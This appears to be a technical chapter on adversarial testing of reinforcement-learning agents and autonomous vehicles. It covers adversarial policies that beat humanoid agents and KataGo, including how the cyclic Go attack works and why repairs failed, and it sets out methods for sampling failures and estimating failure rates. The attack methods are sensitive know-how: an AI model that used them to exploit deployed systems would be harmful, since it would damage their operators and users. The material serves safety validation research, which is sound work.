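An agent that wanders for 100 steps without a collision scores −100. The defence that produced no collisions would rank first if a tester counted only collisions, but its agent scored about the same as one that never reaches the goal. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues acknowledge that this agent avoids the opponent at the expense of its task.

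They also analysed the agents with PRISM, a program that computes probabilities in a Markov model. It calculated a 10% chance that the agent with the distance bonus would reach the goal within 100 steps, and no chance for the others. This is hard to reconcile with the rewards. If the recorded total leaves out the bonus, an average of 23 requires success in at least 64% of runs, because the shortest route scores 91. The mismatch is probably because the model's 36 states record only the agent's cell, although the agent's moves also depend on where the opponent is.

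### Humanoid contests

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, froze the agents under test and trained new opponents against them in simulated robot games. The agents had already been trained in earlier work for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps by self-play (games against old versions of their opponents). The new opponents trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. They received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

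In "You Shall Not Pass", a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a blocker trained by self-play.

To find out how the blocker won, Gleave and colleagues hid it from the runner by replacing its position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position.

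| Blocker | Blocker's wins, runner sees it | Blocker's wins, runner doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

The ordinary blocker did better when the runner couldn't see it, but the adversarial blocker almost always lost in that condition, so it was hardly obstructing the runner. It beat the runner that could see it because the sight of it made the runner move badly.

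Strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the agents in "You Shall Not Pass" or sumo wrestling, where opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games. The same kinds of opponents won 30% to 50% of games in a penalty shoot-out, so the evidence is weaker there. Gleave and colleagues also compared activity inside the agents' networks with activity during normal play. Adversarial opponents caused the most unusual activity, but random opponents caused activity almost as unusual and seldom won, so unusual activity can't explain the defeats by itself.

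The method was less successful in sumo, where a player that falls over loses. One opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and one wrestler fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other wrestlers, adversarial opponents had win rates of 62% and 45%, lower than those of ordinary opponents. Attacks on four-legged "ants" did even worse. Gleave and colleagues think this is because an opponent can manipulate only 15 dimensions of an ant's pose, compared with 24 for a humanoid's. But four legs also make a body harder to topple, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

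Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained only against this blocker could no longer play well against an ordinary one. Training against both mostly avoided this, although the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversarial blocker against each retrained runner, and the new blockers won at least as often as the first adversarial blocker had. They also lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner. Retraining had apparently removed the runner's confusion but left it vulnerable to physical contact.

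### Superhuman Go programs

The humanoids played worse than people would, so their failures might have come from limited skill. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, chooses moves with a neural network and Monte Carlo tree search. Researchers measure its search in visits per move, and a late-2023 version needed only 64 visits to play at a superhuman level.

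Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent against frozen copies of KataGo. A self-play program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, since it is playing itself. The adversary's search predicts them with KataGo's network instead. The attacker must therefore be able to run that network on any position, which is more than black-box access, but doesn't need to see its weights. The adversary started with random weights and would have lost nearly every game against full-strength KataGo, so it trained against early versions first, then later ones, then later ones with more search.

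The first attack won 99.9% of games against the Go program KataGo when KataGo played without search, and it used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. The adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer scoring rules in use, KataGo got no points for territory that contained enemy stones. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

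They trained another adversary against this protected version. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. This *cyclic attack* won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when it searched with 4,096 visits.

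The adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo without the passing rule when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move, 82% at 1 million visits and 72% at 10 million. Chance could easily explain the difference between the last two figures, which come from 50 games each, but the overall decline is clear. Searching 10 million visits is impractical because it takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists positions in which KataGo still missed the correct move after 1 billion visits.

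### Repairing KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions in which a cyclic attack was under way to start 0.08% of its training games. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

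In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and retraining KataGo. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a network that can directly relate distant points on the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that it might misjudge large rings of stones because it used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches.

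| Defence | Earlier attack, before | Earlier attack, after | Newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early passing | 99.9% (no search) | 0% | 95.7% (4,096 visits) |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2023 | 97.3% (4,096 visits) | 0% (32 visits) | 47% (4,096 visits) |
| Nine rounds of retraining | 97% (4,096 visits) | A few per cent | 42% (65,536 visits) |
| New program with a transformer | 97% (4,096 visits, KataGo) | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) |

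More training on ring positions did not solve the problem. A new cyclic attack beat KataGo's December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. A different adversary led that version to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repetition then stopped it from recapturing. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits and took 6% as much computing as KataGo's training. The developer added examples of both attacks to the training games, but another cyclic attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

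The nine rounds of retraining gave partial protection. Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games against the final version at 512 search visits but only 4% at 4,096, whereas the original attack on undefended KataGo had worked well at both low and high visit counts.

In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, KataGo's developer explains why repairs carry over so poorly. Rings differ in size, in the empty points inside and around them, and in whether the stones they enclose can survive. Self-play rarely produces rings, so the network has little experience of these combinations. An adversary usually finds one or two weaknesses and keeps exploiting them because it isn't rewarded for finding others, so retraining against it covers only a small part of the problem. Over the nine rounds, training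 the adversaries also took 18 times as much computing as retraining KataGo.

### Work since 2025

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024; published at a conference in 2025) combines convolutional and transformer layers in one network. An adversary program's success rate fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. This is a substantial improvement, but the earlier repairs also worked well against existing attacks and then failed against new ones.

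KataGo moved to transformer networks in summer 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but these are improvements in ordinary positions. Tseng and colleagues' transformer program lost 78% of games to a cyclic attack, so the new design alone is not a good reason to think the weakness has gone. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with KataGo's creator, still lists circular groups among the things Go programs struggle with.

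Retraining can fail even against an opponent that doesn't change. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in StarCraft II, a strategy video game, in which the agents under attack retrained against three fixed adversaries. The retraining did not converge, and the agents became significantly worse at the normal task.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) finds that agents are brittle in much smaller games, including simplified poker, when an adversary removes some of their available moves. No ordinary opponent can do this. Removing well-chosen moves did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones in a 50-state game, and 4.8 times as much in a related game with 5,531 states. Agents that stored their values in a simple table were vulnerable too, so the problem is not confined to neural networks.

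### Strong play and robustness

Let $U(\pi, \alpha)$ be the probability that an agent with policy $\pi$ beats an opponent $\alpha$, and let $D$ be the mix of opponents it usually meets. Its average and worst-case performance are

$$\mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim D}\left[U(\pi, \alpha)\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{\alpha} U(\pi, \alpha)$$

Suppose one opponent in a million uses the cyclic attack, and the agent beats that opponent 3% of the time and the others 99.9% of the time. That opponent lowers the agent's average win rate by less than 0.0001 percentage points, but the agent's worst-case win rate is at most 3%.

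In practice, a Go program that plays only itself meets an opponent with the same blind spots. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this discourages exploration, leaving both sides with the same faulty way of judging rings. There were still reasons to expect self-play to produce a robust program. Each side tries to beat the other, so training should expose weaknesses that are easy to exploit, and idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

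The Go experiments are the best evidence that strong average play does not imply robustness. KataGo beats professionals, the cyclic adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the cyclic adversary. The humanoid contests show a similar pattern in much weaker agents. The 6×6 grid provides little evidence on this question because its agent was still learning and had no record of strong play.

More search made every version of KataGo harder to beat, so skill does help. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Both they and Tseng and colleagues attacked programs that learned by similar forms of self-play, so training against a varied population of opponents might work better.

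### Opponents that nobody would normally meet

One objection is that these opponents are too unnatural to matter. A sensible blocker would not lie down in front of a runner, and a disturbance model based on ordinary matches would give that behaviour almost no probability. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before them. If nobody wants the agent to fail, such opponents will add little to its failure rate.

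People who have a reason to look for an agent's weaknesses can learn an attack that almost nobody would find by chance. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then used the cyclic attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other players have since beaten several other Go programs the same way.

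The computer adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs it had never trained against. These rates are low, but Wang points out in an online discussion that a player who beat the world's top-ranked human 3.5% of the time would rank in the top 250. The adversary loses to weak amateurs, so its wins reveal a flaw in the programs.

The objection applies more to the passing trick than to the humanoid results. The trick depended on a particular scoring rule, and one simple restriction stopped it. The humanoid blocker's pose was bizarre, but equally bizarre random opponents almost never won, and the runner could have won by ignoring the blocker.

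The objection is stronger in games that aren't zero-sum. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) shows that an adversary rewarded only for lowering another agent's score may ruin the game for both, which the paper calls self-sabotage. If no policy can do well against such an opponent, the agent learns nothing from it. Gleave and colleagues restricted their study to zero-sum games for a similar reason, noting that in driving even the best policy may be exploitable.

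## Finding many kinds of failure and estimating how often they occur

In both the flight-plan tests and the attacks on KataGo, the adversary kept returning to a weakness it had already exploited. This tendency to repeat one *failure mode*, a group of failures that share a cause or pattern, is called *mode collapse*. A developer who fixes that weakness learns nothing about the others.

A search's success rate is also a poor guide to how often the agent fails, because it measures how good the search is at causing failures. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, a trained AST adversary caused a collision in 94.6% of its runs against a commercial truck planner, while 2,000 runs with random sensor noise produced none.

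### The failure distribution

The *failure distribution* is the probability distribution over scenarios, given that they end in failure. To get it, take the disturbance model, remove every sequence that ends safely, and rescale the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1:

$$p^\star(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{I(\mathbf{x})\,p(\mathbf{x})}{P_{\text{fail}}}$$

Here $I(\mathbf{x})$ is 1 if the sequence $\mathbf{x}$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise. A tester who could sample from this distribution would see each failure mode in its true proportion. If one fault causes 30% of the failures in operation, it would cause about 30% of those in the sample.

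Take ten steps of the road scene with the crossing pedestrian. At each step, the pedestrian keeps a steady velocity with probability 0.96, accelerates towards the car's lane with probability 0.01, and accelerates in one of the other three directions with probability 0.03. Suppose the car hits the pedestrian only if there are exactly two accelerations towards the lane and eight steady steps. There are 45 ways to choose the two steps, so

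$$P_{\text{fail}} = 45 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.96^8 \approx 0.00325$$

or about 0.32%. The 45 sequences are equally likely, so the failure distribution gives each a probability of 1/45. An adversary trained to find the most likely failure could settle on any one of them and cause a collision in every run. The tester would then know about one sequence out of 45 and have no idea that the failure rate was 0.32%.

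### Importance sampling

A failure rate estimated from $n$ random trials has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{(1-P_{\text{fail}})/(n P_{\text{fail}})}$. Reducing this error to 10% takes about 30,700 trials, of which about 100 fail.

Importance sampling needs far fewer, because it draws sequences from a distribution $q$ under which failures are common and weights each failure by $p(\mathbf{x})/q(\mathbf{x})$. These weights are correct because multiplying and dividing by $q(\mathbf{x})$ leaves the failure probability the same:

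$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_{\mathbf{x}} p(\mathbf{x})\,I(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{\mathbf{x}} q(\mathbf{x})\,\frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})}\,I(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}\sim q}\left[\frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})}\,I(\mathbf{x})\right]$$

The last expression is an average over runs drawn from $q$, so the tester can estimate it as Uesato and colleagues did, by counting each failure as its weight and each safe run as zero, then averaging. This works only if $q$ gives some probability to every failure that can occur in operation.

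Suppose the tester makes the pedestrian accelerate towards the lane with probability 0.2 at each step and keep steady with probability 0.8. About 30.2% of runs now end in a collision, and each collision has the weight

$$\left(\frac{0.01}{0.2}\right)^2 \left(\frac{0.96}{0.8}\right)^8 \approx 0.01075$$

Multiplying 0.302 by 0.01075 gives 0.00325, the correct failure rate. Because every failure has the same weight, only the number of failures varies from one test to the next, and about 231 runs are enough for a 10% standard error.

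| How the tester draws the ten steps | Runs that fail | Weight of each failure | Runs for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance model | 0.32% | 1 | 30,700 |
| Acceleration with probability 0.2 | 30.2% | 0.01075 | 231 |
| Half the runs from each of the above | 15.3% | 0.0213 | 555 |
| Failure distribution | 100% | 0.00325 | 1 |

The failure distribution is the best possible choice of $q$. Every run drawn from it fails and has a weight of exactly $P_{\text{fail}}$, so a single run gives $P_{\text{fail}}$ exactly. But calculating that weight requires knowing $P_{\text{fail}}$ already, so in practice testers try to approximate the failure distribution.

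### A confident wrong answer

Now suppose the car has a second fault and also hits a pedestrian who accelerates back towards the kerb exactly once and is otherwise steady. This behaviour has probability 10 × 0.01 × 0.96⁹, or about 6.9%, which raises the true failure rate to about 7.2%. The pedestrian never turns back under the sampling distribution above, so the estimate stays near 0.32%, although the true rate is over twenty times higher. After 231 runs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.26% to 0.39%, and more runs would narrow it without correcting the estimate.

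Giving the missing move a tiny probability makes the estimate right on average but hardly helps in any one test. If the pedestrian turns back with probability 0.001 per step, 74% of 231-run tests will miss the second kind of collision, and their estimates will still be about 0.32%. If a test includes it once, the estimate will be about 23%, because that collision has a weight of 52. Testers often look for a few very large weights as a sign of trouble, but all the weights are equal in the 74% of tests that miss the second kind of collision.

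Drawing half the runs from the disturbance model is a simple safeguard, much like the random tests that Uesato and colleagues suggested running alongside guided ones. No weight can then exceed 2, and about eight of 231 runs would reveal the second fault. However, the original problem with one fault now takes 555 runs instead of 231. The safeguard also doesn't help with faults too rare to appear in a few hundred ordinary runs.

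### Working backwards from collisions

One way to construct a good sampling distribution is to compute the probability of failure from every state. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, do this with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the collisions. If $v(s)$ is the probability of failure from state $s$, and disturbance $x$ leads to state $s'$, their adversary picks $x$ with probability

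$$\pi(x \mid s) = p(x \mid s)\,\frac{v(s')}{v(s)}$$

Over a whole run, these fractions multiply to $v(s_N)/v(s_0)$, because all the intermediate values cancel. For a run that ends in failure, $v(s_N) = 1$ and $v(s_0) = P_{\text{fail}}$, so the run has exactly its probability under the failure distribution. The proof assumes that the disturbances control all the randomness in the simulator.

In the ten-step example with one fault, this rule makes the pedestrian accelerate with a probability equal to the number of accelerations still needed divided by the number of steps left. At the first step this is 2/10, or 0.2 as before. But the probability is 1 if the pedestrian still needs two accelerations with two steps left, and 0 after the second acceleration, so every run ends in a collision.

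Corso and colleagues tested a simulated car turning left at a T-junction. They allowed 15 positions and 15 speeds for each vehicle, which gives 900 states once its lane and turn signal are included. Two vehicles have 810,000 joint states, but five have about 600 trillion. The team therefore split the five-car scene into four pairs, each containing the car under test and one other driver, and solved each pair separately. A2T, the method Corso and Kochenderfer used to reuse old adversaries, then combined the four solutions with learned weights. At each step a driver could speed up, brake, switch a turn signal or change plans about turning, and did none of these with probability 0.976.

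| Sampling method | Two cars, runs that fail | Two cars, log-probability | Five cars, runs that fail | Five cars, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance model | 0.8% | −0.31 | 0.11% | −0.44 |
| All disturbances equally likely | 5.0% | −5.29 | 3.3% | −7.37 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | −0.45 | 0.27% | −0.44 |
| Dynamic programming | 16.7% | −0.66 | 22.2% | −0.95 |

In one of the five-car failures, a driver signalled a turn but went straight, and the car under test pulled out in front of that driver.

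An exact solution would produce a collision in every run from a start where one is possible. The shortfall from 100% could come from the coarse division into states or from starts where no collision is possible, and the results don't separate the two. The log-probabilities appear to be averages per step, because the average log-probability over the seven disturbances is −5.27, close to the figure for equally likely disturbances with two cars. If so, a typical ten-step failure from dynamic programming is about 30 times less probable than one from random sampling. That is still a far better match than treating all disturbances as equally likely.

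The method needs access to the simulator's state, and the state has to be small enough to divide up. Four drivers with seven options each have 2,401 combined moves per step, so Corso and colleagues let only one driver deviate at a time, which cut the number to 28. The search therefore can't find collisions that require two drivers to make a mistake at the same moment. They used the adversary only to find failures and left estimating the failure rate for future work.

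### Predicting failures between the test points

If each run is slow, a tester can fit a fast statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose the next runs. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* does this with a Gaussian process, a model that estimates the chance of failure in every untested scenario and the uncertainty of each estimate. The inputs are a few numbers that describe each scenario, how likely those numbers are in operation, and whether each run failed.

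Each round adds three test points. The first is where the model is most uncertain. The second is on the predicted boundary between failure and success, where the predicted chance of failure is close to one half. The third is a random draw from the predicted failure region, weighted by how likely each scenario is in operation. The first two choices also favour scenarios that are common in operation, but less so as the rounds go on. After the last round, the method evaluates the model on a 500 × 500 grid and adds up the operating probabilities of the points where the model predicts failure.

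On three two-dimensional problems with known answers, the estimate after 999 runs was within 1% of the true failure probability. Fitting the same model to randomly placed points gave errors of 26%, 17% and 5%. On the third problem, a plain grid did almost as well as the method, with an error of 0.28% compared with the method's 0.12%.

They also tried each kind of test point separately on a problem with two square failure regions, using 90 runs and averaging over five repeats.

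| Test points used | Runs that fail | Error in the estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain points | 4% | 4% |
| Predicted boundary | 41% | 94% |
| Predicted failure region | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

Refining the boundary found many failures, but its estimate of how often they occur was almost useless because the search stayed in the first region it found. Exploring uncertain points found the fewest failures, but its estimate was nearly as accurate as the full method's. The number of failures these searches found was therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of their estimates.

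The researchers then used a flight simulator to test a neural network that finds runways in camera images. They varied the distance to the runway and the angle of approach, and counted a missed runway as a failure. The network failed in 571 of 999 runs, but the search had chosen two of every three test points from the predicted failure region or its boundary. The estimated failure probability in operation was only 0.58%, so the same number of random tests would have produced about six failures. The true rate is unknown, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed spread of approach angles. The researchers chose that spread by hand and suggest learning it from flight data.

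The time needed to fit the Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs, so ten times as many runs take about a thousand times as long. The final grid limits the method even more. With 500 values per dimension, it needs 250,000 points for two dimensions and about 10²⁷ for ten. Describing a pedestrian's acceleration in two directions over ten time steps takes 20 dimensions. The grid estimate also counts only the failures the model predicts, so it omits any failure region the model misses.

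### Sampling, keeping the least safe and retraining

In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) train a diffusion model to generate long sequences of disturbances. A diffusion model is a neural network, also used in image generators, that learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling its training data. Here each example is a whole sequence of disturbances. The tester has to supply a disturbance model and a score for how close each run came to failure.

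The algorithm, called DiFS, starts by drawing thousands of sequences from the disturbance model, running them and training the network on the sequences and their scores. It then repeats four steps:

1. Ask the network for sequences with scores between the current threshold and failure.
2. Run them in the simulator and record their actual scores.
3. Lower the threshold so that a fixed share of the new runs, such as the least safe half, falls below it.
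4. Retrain the network on every sequence so far that scored below the threshold.

The loop stops when the threshold reaches failure. The network learns from near misses first, so it can start learning before it encounters a rare failure.

Delecki and colleagues used two measures to compare the generated failures with 1,000 true failures from very long random tests. They drew a neighbourhood around each true failure, just large enough to reach its fifth-nearest true failure. *Coverage* is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated failure, so it falls when the search misses a whole group of failures. *Density* measures how closely the generated failures cluster where true failures are common, and it can exceed 1.

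One test was a simulated Moon lander with errors in its measured position and angle at each of 200 steps, so each sequence had 400 numbers. Landing outside the pad counted as a failure. The other test was an F-16 autopilot that pulls up to avoid the ground, with 1,200 numbers per sequence.

| System | Method | Runs that fail | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | DiFS | 67% | 0.65 | 0.88 |
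| Lander | AST | 91% | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Lander | Cross-entropy method | 0% | none | none |
| F-16 | DiFS | 69% | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| F-16 | AST | 41% | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy method | 42% | 0.74 | 0.34 |

AST showed clear mode collapse on the lander. It had the highest failure rate, but its failures came close to only 3% of the true ones. The result is valid, but the comparison is slightly unfair to AST, which looks for the single most likely failure and was not designed to sample the rest. The lander fails about once in 1.8 million ordinary runs, so collecting its true failures took 2 billion runs, or 520 days on one processor core. Each search method had 100,000 runs.

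Perfect sampling would give a coverage of about 0.97, not 1. If the generated failures came from the true distribution, each of a true failure's five nearest neighbours would be equally likely to be true or generated, so all five would be true about one time in 32. DiFS therefore did about as well on the F-16 as this measure can show. But coverage gives every failure equal weight, so missing a mode that causes 1% of failures can lower it by only about 0.01. The reference sample can also miss modes. A mode that causes 0.1% of failures has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 true failures, and no score based on that sample would then show that the search had missed it.

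DiFS doesn't estimate the failure rate, and the 67% for the lander describes only the trained network. Estimating the rate by importance sampling with the network would need the probability the network assigns to each sequence. The algorithm also never reweights its samples by the disturbance model, so the network's errors in an early round can carry over into later ones.

If the simulator can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each disturbance alters the outcome, a tester can avoid training a generator. In *Model-Based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) use gradients to sample the failure distribution with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard statistical method. They run several chains of samples at once to reach separate modes, and report better coverage with fewer runs than black-box methods, but many simulators can't provide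 gradients.

### A four-way intersection

DiFS assumes that every run starts from the same state. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, gave the network the starting positions and velocities as an extra input, so that one network could generate failures for many starts. In their simulation, the car under test approaches a four-way intersection from the south. One other car comes from any of the four roads, with a random starting position, speed, destination and driving style. The car under test measures the other car's relative position and velocity 23 times, the network chooses the error in each measurement, and a collision counts as a failure.

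A separate network was trained for each road the other car could come from, with the least safe 10% of runs kept each time. Training took between 16 and 90 hours on one graphics card. For comparison, random sampling was used to collect over a thousand true failures per road, which took three weeks on a computer cluster.

| Other car's road | Random runs | True failures | Failures per million | Diffusion runs that fail | Cross-entropy runs that fail | Diffusion coverage | Cross-entropy coverage |
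|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707.2 million | 1,028 | 1.45 | 21.3% | 0% | 0.80 | none |
| West | 50 million | 1,083 | 21.7 | 0.94% | 0.69% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 11 million | 1,017 | 92.5 | 1.60% | 1.38% | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| North | 2.5 million | 1,892 | 757 | 0.48% | 1.30% | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The benefit varies widely. With the other car on the south road, the network produced failures about 147,000 times as often as random sampling, and the cross-entropy method found none. On the north road, even after the longest training of the four, the network produced failures only six times as often as random sampling, and the cross-entropy method found them more often than the network did. Wang and colleagues attribute the low rates to the variety of errors the network tries, some of which don't cause a crash. The other driver's random behaviour must also contribute, since the same measurement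 errors can end in a collision one time and not the next.

Wang and colleagues conclude that coverage was high in all four cases. That is doubtful for the west road, where fewer than half of the true failures had a generated failure near them. Their method scored higher than the cross-entropy method on coverage and density in every case, but the cross-entropy method fits a simple bell-shaped distribution, and they tested no stronger alternative.

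The failure rates are poor evidence of how often real cars would fail, because Wang and colleagues chose the noise level to produce a reasonable number of failures. The printed standard deviation of the noise is about 2.6 units, while a lane in the simulator is 0.04 units wide. The car under test was therefore driving almost blind, unless the program rescales the noise elsewhere.

### Keeping the worst case of each type

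Another approach forces variety by giving each type of behaviour its own place in an archive. The tester picks a few features of a run and divides their range into cells. For the crossing pedestrian, ten bands of impact speed and four directions of movement make 40 cells. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) describes MAP-Elites, the best-known algorithm of this kind. The algorithm copies scenarios from the archive, alters the copies and runs them. A new scenario enters its cell if the cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring scenario. A severe high-speed crash cannot replace a low-speed one, because the two are in different cells.

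Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, used MAP-Elites to test robots that try to infer what a human operator wants and help with it. They varied the surroundings and the human's actions together. The resulting archive covered the space of scenarios better than random sampling or ordinary optimisation. Some of the failures it contained confirmed earlier theory, while others revealed unexpected behaviour in two published algorithms. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) extends the approach to games with one or several players by combining the archive with CMA-ES, an optimiser that adjusts its search according to which changes have worked so far. It also suggests using the archive as training data.

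The features that define an archive limit the variety of failures it can hold. If two faults produce the same impact speed and direction, they fall in the same cell, and the archive keeps only one. Adding features helps, but four features with ten bands each already make 10,000 cells. An archive gives a developer a varied list of faults to examine, but it can't provide a failure rate, because a one-in-a-billion crash takes up as much of it as a common one.

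*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) presents a method that selects each test using a rule meant to find failures that are both likely and varied. The method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods in driving, robot manipulation and four-legged walking.

### How many failure modes are left?

Counting failure modes requires a rule for when two failures belong to the same mode. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing self-driving cars, turns each failed run into a sequence of events, such as a lane change followed by braking, and groups runs with similar sequences. A more detailed list of events would produce more modes from the same failed runs, so a count of modes is hard to interpret without knowing the rule.

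Given such a rule, a tester can estimate the chance that the next run will show a new failure mode. I. J. Good's 1953 formula divides the number of modes seen exactly once by the number of runs. If five modes have each appeared once in 1,000 random runs, the chance is about 0.5%. But a tester who checks this estimate repeatedly and stops when it looks low will underestimate the chance.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive an upper bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it. Imagine the tester betting that the chance of a new mode is below $u$, starting with a wealth of 1. Each run multiplies the wealth by

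$$1 + \lambda(u - Z)$$

where $Z$ is 1 if the run shows a new mode and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. As long as the chance is $u$ or more, the wealth can't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. When it does reach 20, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below $u$.

With $u = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 1$, the wealth reaches 20 after 302 runs without a new mode, close to the 300 runs that the rule of three requires. One new mode would cut the wealth to a hundredth of its value. New modes are common early in testing, so Li and colleagues average over many bet sizes and starting times.

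A test of the method used about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents. A language model identified the failures, and a clustering program sorted them into 538 types. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new type was below 10%. That is a modest assurance for so much testing, though the method gave tighter bounds than Good's formula did.

The bound applies to runs drawn from ordinary operation. An adversary's runs can be used only if the tester knows the probability of each one and the ratio $p/q$ has a fixed upper limit. Li and colleagues suggest guaranteeing that limit by drawing a fixed share of runs from ordinary operation, as in the pedestrian example. Many learned adversaries don't provide usable probabilities for their runs, so the failures they find can't be used in the bound.

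Even a very low bound doesn't rule out unseen failure modes. A mode with a probability of one in 10 million has a 99.97% chance of not appearing in 3,045 random runs, and a tester would need about 30 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A targeted search may find it much sooner, but a search that finds nothing may have missed the region where the mode occurs. Li and colleagues add that sampling also can't put an upper bound on expected harm if an event too rare to detect can do unlimited damage.

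Ruling out a failure mode requires an argument that covers every case. In a small grid, solving the equations for all states does this. For larger programs, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines proof with sampling. A solver first tries to prove whether failures occur in whole regions of inputs, and the method then samples at random only from the regions the solver can't resolve. This helps most when failures are rare and concentrated in a few regions, but any guarantee that no failure remains applies only to the regions the solver has covered.

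## Telling an agent's fault from an impossible test

A list of failures helps a developer only if the agent could have avoided them. If the adversary walls off the goal or rams the car under test from behind, no change to the agent would prevent the failure. A search that rewards every failure equally will often return such cases because they are the easiest to cause.

Suppose a robot has to cross a grid without stepping on lava, and it fails. The failure has four possible causes, and each needs a different repair.

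| Cause | Example | What needs to change |
|---|---|---|
| The task was unsolvable | Lava surrounds the goal | The layout |
| The adversary broke the rules | It puts lava under the robot in mid-move | The limits on the adversary |
| The agent had a wrong or incomplete model | The robot's map leaves out lava | The agent's inputs or reward |
| The agent chose badly | The map shows the lava, but the robot steps in | The agent's planning or training |

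### Checking each task with a planner

Regret-based training methods use a second agent to steer away from unsolvable levels. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) uses a planner instead. Its method, AIProbe, has three steps.

The first step generates varied tasks by *Latin hypercube sampling*, which divides each parameter's range into equal intervals and takes one value from each. With 100 samples of a grid's width, one falls in each hundredth of the range. This spreads the samples evenly over each parameter, but not over all combinations of values. Two parameters with 100 intervals each have 10,000 combinations, and 100 samples cover at most 100 of them.

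Next, the planner tries to solve each task. It can take the same actions as the agent but doesn't use the agent's model. It finds out what an action does by trying it in the simulator. It estimates how many actions the goal requires, tries random sequences of that length, and continues from wherever they end. After reaching an unsafe state, it backs up and tries something else. If it finds no plan, a breadth-first search, which tries all shorter sequences before longer ones, is supposed to confirm that none exists.

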